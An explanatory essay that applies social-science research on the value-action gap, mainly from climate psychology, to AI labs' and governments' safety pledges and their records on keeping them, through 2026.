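# Why stated concern about AI risk often fails to change what leaders and developers do

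## What a value-action gap is and how climate research measures it

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the statement. All three companies have since continued to train and release more capable models.

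Social scientists use the term "value-action gap" for cases where a person or organisation says it values or fears something but doesn't act accordingly. "Attitude-behaviour gap" and "intention-behaviour gap" are near-synonyms, but they are narrower because attitudes and intentions are different things and researchers measure them differently. The term "value-action gap" comes from work on environmental policy. Climate change has become the standard example, partly because concern about it is so common and partly because people could act on that concern in so many ways, from sorting rubbish to giving up a car. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the United States, the share of the public that pollsters class as "Alarmed" about climate change grew by 11 percentage points between 2014 and 2024, while greenhouse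 gas emissions from homes and commercial buildings have stayed roughly level for thirty years.

That comparison is only suggestive. The newly alarmed are about a ninth of the population, and emissions from buildings also depend on population growth, the weather and the fuel that power stations burn. To show a gap, a researcher has to measure the concern and actions of the same people, which is the hardest part.

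### From missing information to a list of barriers

Models from the beginning of the 1970s assumed that knowledge of a problem led to concern about it, and that concern changed behaviour. They attributed inaction to ignorance, so informing the public about saving energy should have been enough to make people do it. Kollmuss and Agyeman (2002), in *Mind the Gap*, recount that research soon refuted these "deficit" models, finding that in most cases greater knowledge and awareness did not lead to greener behaviour. Governments kept relying on the idea anyway. Britain ran a "Save It" energy campaign in the mid-1970s and in 1998 launched another, "Are You Doing Your Bit?", on much the same assumption.

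Writing in 1999 about a community sustainability project in Huntingdonshire, James Blake called the failure to act on one's concerns the value-action gap and argued that a lack of information was only part of the cause. He grouped the obstacles into three categories. Individuality covers temperament and competing attitudes, such as lack of interest. Responsibility covers people who feel that they cannot influence the outcome or that someone else should, often because they distrust the institutions asking them to change. (Psychologists now tend to treat these two feelings separately, as perceived efficacy and diffusion of responsibility.) Practicality covers lack of time, money or facilities, which can stop people whatever they believe.

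Blake also borrowed a point from the sociologists Michael Redclift and Ted Benton that psychologists tend to overlook. They argue that appeals for "us" to change our ways fail because the power to make a difference is very unevenly distributed, not because people are irrational. That is a fair excuse for a householder, but not for the head of a frontier lab (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability), who has far more power to make a difference.

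Kollmuss and Agyeman reviewed the competing models and concluded that no single framework could include all the factors. They also disagreed with Blake, who thought individual barriers mattered most to people with weak environmental concern. Their own concern was strong, yet they flew from the United States to Europe every year to see their families, and they admit that this need overrode their sense of responsibility. This is only an anecdote, but any account of the gap must allow for the possibility that people with sincere, strong concern will still act on a stronger want.

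In surveys, people in poorer countries rank the environment lower among the most pressing problems than people in rich countries do. But when asked to rate how severe each problem is, people in poor and rich countries alike give the environment a high score. Ratings don't force people to choose between problems, because they can rate every problem as severe, and most public statements about AI risk are ratings.

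The longest catalogue of obstacles came from Gifford, in *The Dragons of Inaction* (2011), who listed 29 psychological barriers in seven families:

- limited cognition, which takes in ignorance, uncertainty, optimism and the discounting of distant risks;
- ideologies, among them the faith that technology will solve the problem and the urge to defend the existing system;
- comparisons with other people, including social norms;
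- sunk costs, under which he put financial investments, habits and conflicting goals;
- "discredence", his word for mistrust and denial;
- perceived risks of changing, whether to one's money, standing or time;
- limited behaviour, such as token gestures, or savings in one place that people spend on emissions in another.

Gifford separated structural barriers from all of these. A low-income family may be unable to buy solar panels, and people in a village without buses may have to drive, but his list covers people who could act and do not. He offered it as a preliminary taxonomy. Its 29 entries overlap and are not weighted, so researchers can always find one that fits a past failure to act, but the list is little help in predicting who will act. Gifford also noted that some people cut emissions without meaning to, for example by cycling to work for their health or giving up flying to spend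 time with their children, so both action and inaction are imperfect evidence of how concerned someone is.

### Attitude, intention, report and deed

Studies of the gap measure up to four things, and confusing one with another causes a good deal of misunderstanding. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), the most thorough recent review, defines an attitude as an overall evaluation of something. In a typical questionnaire, people rate "my avoiding red meat" on a scale from bad to good. An intention is a decision to do a particular thing, such as exercising five times a week. Reported behaviour is what people later tell the researcher they did, and observed behaviour is what a source such as a meter reading or an attendance register shows without relying on their account.

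Observed behaviour is the hardest of these to collect, and many climate studies measure intentions instead. Dablander and colleagues (2025) argued that studies of climate interventions must measure behaviour to support meaningful conclusions. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, whose own study had measured only intentions, agreed in *Reply to Dablander et al.* (2025) that changing behaviour was a key goal but denied that it was the only valid one.

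The scope of a measure matters as much as its type. According to Kollmuss and Agyeman, comparisons of people's attitudes to climate change with how much they drive usually show no correlation, because the attitude is much broader than the behaviour. The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein concluded that researchers should measure the attitude towards the act itself. This raises the correlation but reveals less about climate concern, since people may prefer driving for unrelated reasons, such as staying dry. The same problem of scope arises when comparing the statement "AI could be catastrophic" with a decision to release a model. The statement expresses an attitude to a technology, so researchers need to ask separately whether the speaker thinks delaying that release would be good.

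Timing also matters, because some apparent hypocrisy is a change of mind between two surveys. Kollmuss and Agyeman mention that an overwhelming majority of the Swiss opposed nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident, yet a later proposal to halt new reactors for ten years passed only narrowly. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intentions and later behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions had held steady and 0.27 among those whose intentions had wavered.

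A correlation runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), and its square gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other. Conner and Norman combined six meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of many earlier ones. Attitudes correlated with later behaviour at 0.30 across 426 studies, and intentions at 0.42 across 465, which correspond to about 9% and 18% of the variation in behaviour. When the analysis accounted for past behaviour, the correlations fell to 0.14 and 0.22, so much of the apparent effect of attitudes is people continuing to do what they already did. These figures cover behaviour in general, much of it related to health. The meta-analysis *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (2025), which covers only exercise and includes more than 47,000 people, found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour, close to Conner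 and Norman's 0.42.

The standard figure for environmental behaviour comes from *Twenty years after Hines, Hungerford, and Tomera* (Bamberg and Möser, 2007), which pooled 57 samples and fitted a model in which all psychological factors affect behaviour through intention. Intention explained 27% of the variation in pro-environmental behaviour. Attitude, a sense of control over the act and a feeling of moral obligation together explained 52% of the variation in intention. Awareness of the problem had the most indirect effect, working through guilt, norms and people's views about who had caused the damage, which partly explains why information campaigns disappoint.

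Explaining 27% of the variation is a respectable result in psychology, but it leaves nearly three quarters to habit, cost, circumstance and measurement error. "Explained" here means that intention and behaviour are correlated, which doesn't show whether the intention produced the behaviour or whether something else, such as a well-paid job near a railway station, caused both.

### What happens when intentions change

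Experiments avoid this problem. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviewed 47 experimental tests that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group. In each test, the treatment had strengthened people's intentions, and researchers then measured their behavior. The paper expressed the effects on intentions and on behavior as d, the difference between the two groups' averages in units of standard deviation (the typical spread between people). A d of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

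The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64% of it. With no effect, both figures would be 50%. Stronger intentions therefore do lead to action, but to rather less of it than the change in intentions would suggest.

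Even 0.36 may overstate the effect of intentions on behaviour. Conner and Norman note that in 15 other experiments in the same review, the treatments failed to shift intentions (d = 0.07) but still changed behaviour (d = 0.20). Something other than intention, perhaps greater confidence, must have changed behaviour in those experiments, and it presumably contributed in the 47 that did shift intentions. The effect was also weaker where people had little control over the behaviour, where the behaviour was habitual, and where researchers waited longer before measuring it.

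Later meta-analyses found a similar gap, but its size varied widely. In 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions changed by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15. In 25 experiments on exercise and diet, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41. In 87 interventions that targeted attitudes instead, reviewed by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues in 2016, attitudes changed by 0.47 and behaviour by 0.38. Behaviour therefore changed between a third and four fifths as much as the intention or attitude that was supposed to drive it. Sheeran and Webb (2016) point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that how well something predicts behaviour does not show how much changing it will change behaviour. Sheeran has also estimated, more crudely, that about 47% of people who intend to act fail to do so, a figure repeated in *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine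 in Hong Kong*.

These findings help interpret studies that measure only intentions. Remshard and colleagues assigned 1,201 Americans who were already worried about the climate to talk with a personalised chatbot, talk with an ordinary one, search the web or do nothing. The personalised chatbot raised people's intentions to take feasible, high-impact steps by about 0.22 compared with a web search. The researchers did not measure what participants went on to do. If behaviour changed in the proportion that Webb and Sheeran found, the effect on behaviour would be about 0.12, which is small enough for most studies to miss.

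### The Campbell paradigm: consistent people with weak attitudes

Some researchers doubt that the gap is large. Maio, a psychologist then at Cardiff University, complained in *Why the famous value-action gap is smaller than you think* (2011) that environmental campaigners had concluded from surveys that the gap was unbridgeable, despite extensive evidence that values motivate behaviour. The psychologist Donald Campbell raised a more radical objection in the 1960s, which Florian Kaiser and colleagues revived in 2010 as the Campbell paradigm. They argue that much of the gap comes from ignoring how much harder some acts are than others.

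*The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* (Kaiser and Wilson, 2019) explains the idea by analogy with a mathematics test. A pupil who can add but cannot integrate is not inconsistent, because integration is harder, and the point at which the pupil starts to fail indicates the pupil's ability. Environmental acts also differ in difficulty. Admitting to some concern in a survey is among the easiest, recycling paper is a little harder, cycling to work is harder still, and doing without a car is among the hardest. The harder the acts a person is willing to do, the stronger the person's attitude. Difficulty here covers anything that makes an act harder to do, including effort, time, money and the discomfort of going against what other people expect.

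Campbell's original version was strict: anyone who performed a hard act had to perform every easier one too. Kaiser and colleagues replaced it with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that deals in probabilities. If p is the probability that a given person performs a given act, then

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = attitude − difficulty

The left-hand side is the log-odds of acting, the natural logarithm of the chance that the person acts divided by the chance that the person does not. When attitude and difficulty are equal, the person has a 50% chance of acting. Researchers estimate attitude and difficulty from the data and place them on the same scale. An act is difficult if few people do it, and a person has a strong attitude if they do many acts, including difficult ones.

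In an example with invented numbers, signing a petition has a difficulty of −2 and giving up a car has a difficulty of 3. For somebody with an attitude of 0, the log-odds of signing are 0 − (−2) = 2, or odds of about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. The log-odds of giving up the car are 0 − 3 = −3, or odds of about 1 to 20, a probability of 5%. The table adds two people with stronger attitudes.

| Strength of attitude | Signs the petition (difficulty −2) | Gives up the car (difficulty 3) |
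|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 5% |
| 2 | 98% | 27% |
| 4 | over 99% | 73% |

The person in the top row will very probably sign the petition and then drive home. A campaigner would call that a value-action gap, but under the Campbell paradigm there is nothing to explain, because a single mild attitude produced both results. The petition column also shows that nearly everyone signs, so a signature hardly separates the mildly concerned from the devoted, and only the harder act tells them apart. *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries* (2022), which applies the paradigm, therefore argues that researchers must look at a range of acts before judging how committed anyone is.

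A stronger attitude and a lower difficulty can also have the same effect. If better buses, for example, cut the difficulty of giving up the car from 3 to 1, the mildly concerned person's chance of doing it rises from 5% to 27%, the same increase as if their attitude had risen from 0 to 2. *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* (2014) reports that, for environmental protection, the paradigm holds for approximately 95% of people in a given society, though this figure comes from the paradigm's own proponents.

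An obvious objection, which Campbell himself shared, is that it is circular to infer an attitude from behaviour and then explain the behaviour by the attitude. Kaiser and Wilson argue that researchers can avoid this by estimating the attitude from one set of acts and using it to predict a different set. They tried this on survey data from the 1984 American presidential election. They used 44 opinions and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale to place each voter on a single scale, which accounted for 72% of the variation in how people later said they had voted. The scale raised the chance of classifying a voter correctly from 58% to 87%.

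That result is far better than the usual 9% or 18%, and it answers the charge of circularity, but it is a weak test of the paradigm's claim about difficulty. Voting for Reagan took the same trip to the polling station as voting for Mondale, so difficulty barely affected the choice, and Kaiser and Wilson concede that the example lacks the ordering of items by difficulty that the paradigm normally requires. The election does show how small the gap can be when the act is easy, specific and close at hand, since intentions and reported votes correlated at 0.91.

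The formula assumes that an act is about equally hard for everybody, but doing without a car is easier in a city than on a farm. Kaiser and Wilson accept that researchers have to check this assumption in each setting. Calling an attitude "weak" can also mislead. Kollmuss and Agyeman, who fly to Europe every year, would count as people whose environmental attitude was too weak to make them give up seeing their families. Most people would rather say that they cared a great deal about the environment but cared about something else more. The calculation is the same under either description, but the blame and the remedy differ. The paradigm does help researchers find real inconsistency, in people who don't do something that is no harder than what they already do.

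Nearly all of this evidence comes from households, patients and voters, but the AI question concerns executives, staff and officials. Researchers can estimate how hard it is to give up a car because millions of people face that choice. Only a handful of people have ever been able to hold back a frontier model, so researchers cannot estimate the difficulty of doing so in the same way, and the correlations of 0.30 and 0.42 cannot be used as estimates for AI. Someone answering a climate survey usually gains nothing by sounding worried, while an executive who warns about AI is speaking to investors, recruits and regulators, any of whom may reward or punish the warning.

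## What AI companies and governments promised on safety, and what they did

The extinction statement of May 2023 did not commit its signatories to any action. According to its short introduction, it was meant to open up discussion and show worried experts how many others shared their view. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'* named Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among hundreds of signatories, along with the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, regularly grades AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) also lists as signatories Anthropic's president and two more of its co-founders, a board member and a co-founder of OpenAI, two more Google DeepMind executives, and two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It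 lists nobody from Meta or from Mistral, the largest French developer.

Critics suspected the signatories' motives from the first day. The linguist Emily Bender told Vice that the statement looked like a media stunt that made the technology seem more powerful than it was and drew attention away from harms it was already doing. A week earlier, Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its planned AI Act. Vice linked the threat to a rule on disclosing copyrighted training data, which has little to do with extinction, so Altman could have opposed the rule and still feared extinction from AI.

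Signing the statement was about as easy as signing a petition, so it shows little about what the companies would give up. Promises are more useful for measuring a value-action gap because they specify an action and sometimes a date.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies agreed to attack their own models before release to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models could do, study risks to society, and apply AI to major problems such as disease.

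*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. For example, the promise on societal risk became four questions about whether the company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. A company scored a point only if its own publications, rather than leaks, news reports or outside analyses, showed that it had taken the action.

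The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. Companies scored by far the lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The White House set up no way to monitor compliance, so two years later academics had to reconstruct it from blog posts and technical reports. The resulting scores therefore don't show that companies broke 47% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with a good programme for catching insider thieves has reason to keep it secret. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own and had few weights to protect. The scores may also overstate what companies did. Almost any safety work would justify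 a yes to "does the company advance AI safety research?", and Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the promises changed what companies did.

Since then, companies have become less willing to answer such questions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores how much developers disclose, asks companies to prepare reports on their own practices. In 2024, 74% of the companies it contacted agreed, but in 2025 only 30% did. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that prepared reports in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM and the start-up Writer, however, raised their scores considerably.

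### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies made much stronger promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, a public collection of AI policy documents, committed each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below the thresholds. Keeping that last promise would require giving up revenue, position, pay or votes.

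The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, checked the 16 companies after the deadline. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, uses the Midas Project's tracker and divides the ten into four that had partly complied and six that had fallen short.

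Some companies that missed the deadline published frameworks later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Ten of them were from the original group of 16, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. The six from the original group that had not published were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The work involved cannot explain the delay, since writing such a document takes a few people a few months and smaller companies than Samsung have done it.

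xAI met the February deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders and took another six months to produce a fuller version, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The fuller version, xAI (2025), covers malicious use and loss of control, but describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". xAI had released its Grok 4 model a month earlier, in July 2025, without the safety report that leading developers usually publish, although it had agreed in Seoul to disclose what its models could do, Fortune (2025) reported.

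Google has also had trouble publishing its reports on time. In early 2026 it released an updated version of its Deep Think system, relying on an evaluation of an earlier model. When Model Republic asked about this, the company replied that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Model Republic took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. If so, Google published the promised report a week late, though it may well have done the testing on time.

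### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made one of the few safety promises that contained a number. In July 2023 it set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over the four years. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI's computing power has grown so much since then that a fifth of the 2023 amount would be a small part of what the company uses today.

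OpenAI still appears to have broken the promise. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power, and press reports citing people who knew its work put its share far below 20%. Altman agreed that there was much more to do and said OpenAI was committed to doing it. The company moved the remaining researchers to other teams, where alignment work (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) continued without a guaranteed budget.

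OpenAI's pledge of computing power had no schedule and no outside auditor, so the company could always have said that the computing power would come later. The safety team also had to compete with colleagues who wanted the same chips for products, which made the pledge harder to keep than a promise to publish a document.

### How outside graders rate the companies

Two organisations have graded the leading companies against more detailed criteria. One of them, the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, examined the companies' safety frameworks. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who in the company has the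 authority to decide.

Of the 12 companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and several measured their own risk relative to what competitors were doing.

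Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since airlines have had decades to learn from accidents. But they also calculated that a company that copied its rivals' best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from measures that at least one competitor has already agreed to take. The study graded companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a score may not reflect how careful a company is in practice.

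The Future of Life Institute also looks at companies' conduct, as far as outsiders can see it. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for preventing an AI catastrophe), governance, and information sharing. They drew on 37 indicators, including benchmark results, outside testing before release, whistleblower protections, and the companies' records on legislation. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

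On the scorecard, where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Existential safety was the weakest area. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in it, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. These are low grades for the three companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement, though those three still did better than the companies whose leaders had said less.

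These grades warrant some caution because one of the 37 indicators rewards companies for answering the institute's survey, and another for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it. In the survey, Anthropic and Meta said that they had put most of the policies in their frameworks into full effect. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although California law now imposes one.

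No corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed the statement on superintelligence, but Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai, did. Z.ai is one of the companies that never published a safety framework, and the panel gave it an F for existential safety. Mistral got the same grade, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics". Z.ai therefore has a far wider value-action gap than Mistral, which has hardly any gap except that it signed the Seoul commitments.

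The index's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came near dangerous thresholds. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its own binding commitment with a recommendation to the whole industry. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they publicly explain why, but Stelling and colleagues had already found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification.

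Companies have sometimes kept a promise that cost them money. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Giving up a contract is better evidence of sincerity than signing a pledge, but such a promise can still be narrow. When journalists later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, and that the use would not have violated the company's limits anyway because a human made the final decision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each once banned all military uses, and all four reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

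### Calls for regulation and the record on specific bills

Altman told the United States Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models and require outside audits. That year OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act, arguing that general models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless somebody adapted them for a risky use. Google DeepMind and Meta made similar arguments. By 2025 Altman was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He may have changed his mind, but by then his company had far more to lose from licensing.

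American state bills give a cleaner comparison because companies had to respond to specific texts. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, mainly requires transparency. SB 315 is a 2026 Illinois law on frontier AI safety. The table shows the companies' positions as the Future of Life Institute recorded them.

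| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concerns, then cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | Endorsed |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Trade group opposed |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported | No public stance | No public stance |

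A company can call for regulation and still oppose a particular bill, since bills can be bad. OpenAI said that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage, and in 2025 it urged California to follow federal and international standards rather than add its own. A company might sincerely want one national law instead of 50 state ones. But OpenAI and Meta also asked Congress to override state AI laws when no federal law on frontier safety existed. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that Congress considered overriding the state laws without passing anything to replace them. Anyone who wanted strong national rules had good reason to keep the state laws until those rules passed. Anthropic took that position in 2025, though it too prefers a federal framework.

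OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill counts in its favour. But it came after California and New York had passed their own laws, when a third state's rules probably added less to the company's costs than the first state's had threatened to. OpenAI presented the bill as a step towards a common baseline among the states, which is consistent with its long-standing objection to a patchwork of state laws.

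Political spending has since overtaken lobbying. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz set up Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections). It has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 to fight what it calls burdensome regulation, including safety testing before release and legal liability, and had spent almost $16 million by May 2026. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company does not directly fund any super PAC. That distinction is fair, but a co-founder's money is still evidence of what the company's leaders want.

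Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. The donation is consistent with the company's stated views but doesn't settle its motive, because rules can also help a large company that already complies with them. Mensch argues that big developers exaggerate the danger to win regulation that shuts out smaller rivals. His theory doesn't easily explain why Google and Meta, which could afford compliance as easily as anyone, opposed the bills in the table.

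### Governments from Bletchley to the end of 2026

Governments made their first joint statement on AI risk, the Bletchley Declaration, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They resolved to study the risks together, but they set no limits on what anyone could build.

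Governments took some action. Britain spent £100 million on a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, the United States opened its own institute, and by late 2024 several countries had formed a network to work on testing. According to the UK government, countries at the Seoul summit aimed to work with companies and researchers to develop proposals on severe AI risks in time for the French summit.

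That summit, held in Paris in February 2025, moved away from safety. It ended with very large investments in AI, and the American vice president, JD Vance, used it to criticise "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign even a statement on AI ethics. Kraus describes the same shift in other forums that year. The G7 had drawn up a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, but the statement on AI that its leaders issued in June 2025 did not contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI.

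The change of president in Washington explains only part of this, as Kraus shows. France had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models but turned against the idea in late 2023, a year before the American election. Between the proposal and the reversal, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former minister in President Macron's government, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. Governments also kept up some safety work. Their institutes continued testing models together, and American states continued passing laws.

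In 2026, new AI models prompted the US government to move back towards intervention. Within days of Fable 5's public release in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security. The order relied on export controls, not on any of the safety promises of the previous three years. A few weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request so that officials could assess it, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

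Alongside these interventions, President Trump issued an executive order in June calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In August, the administration announced its framework for evaluating models but did not publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether companies comply with it, a weakness shared by the 2023 White House commitments. The government has more leverage this time, because a company that declines a voluntary test now knows that an export order is possible.

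British ministers have spoken strongly about AI risk for longer than most, but they have yet to legislate. In 2025 they repeatedly delayed an AI bill while publishing a plan for AI opportunities. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that he has since indicated that such an agreement should come before any British law. Burnham could defend this order by arguing that one medium-sized country cannot control the technology alone, but it makes a promise within Parliament's power depend on other governments.

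The international agreements of late 2026 require little of their signatories. In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It commits them to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but it has no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

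Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI that month. Trump mentioned joint guardrails afterwards but did not describe them, and the US treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed to limit AI in nuclear decisions.

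Very few of these steps legally bind a frontier lab. The EU's AI Act does, and companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code in full, and Meta declined to sign. State laws in California, New York and Illinois also create legal duties, and export orders bind their recipients. The Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul commitments, the American testing framework, the Paris Call and the understandings between Washington and Beijing carry no penalties for companies.

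Law can also make a voluntary promise binding. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own published framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues observe that it is unclear what counts as a violation, and the discretionary wording they found in most frameworks will make violations hard to prove. The law may even encourage companies to write less demanding frameworks, which are harder to violate.

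On 3 September 2026, five state lawmakers behind the Californian, New York and Illinois AI safety laws published an open letter, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). It asked the frontier labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, with independent third-party checks. Pacing here means deliberately slowing frontier development until safety work has caught up. The lawmakers said they were asking because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that they were not offering the framework as a replacement for government action.

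The letter has no legal force, but it responds to an argument the companies had made themselves. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all of these commitments were conditional. They depended on well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first. The lawmakers were asking them to start negotiating those terms, a much smaller step than a pause. Negotiating would also make it harder for each company to keep citing the others as its reason for waiting.

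The table compares the main promises with their results. The last column is a judgement of how much sacrifice keeping each promise would require, and the cases are too few and too varied to support a firm rule. Even promises that required little sacrifice often went unkept, though Anthropic kept one that required a lot.

| Promise | What followed | Was keeping it costly? |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Public evidence for 53% on average, but 17% for the security of model weights | Mostly no, though strong security is expensive |
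| Seoul: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Six of 16 companies fully complied; ten had published one by December 2025 | No |
| Seoul: do not build or release a model whose risks exceed the thresholds | Four leading companies had weakened their pause pledges by mid-2026 | Yes, in revenue and position |
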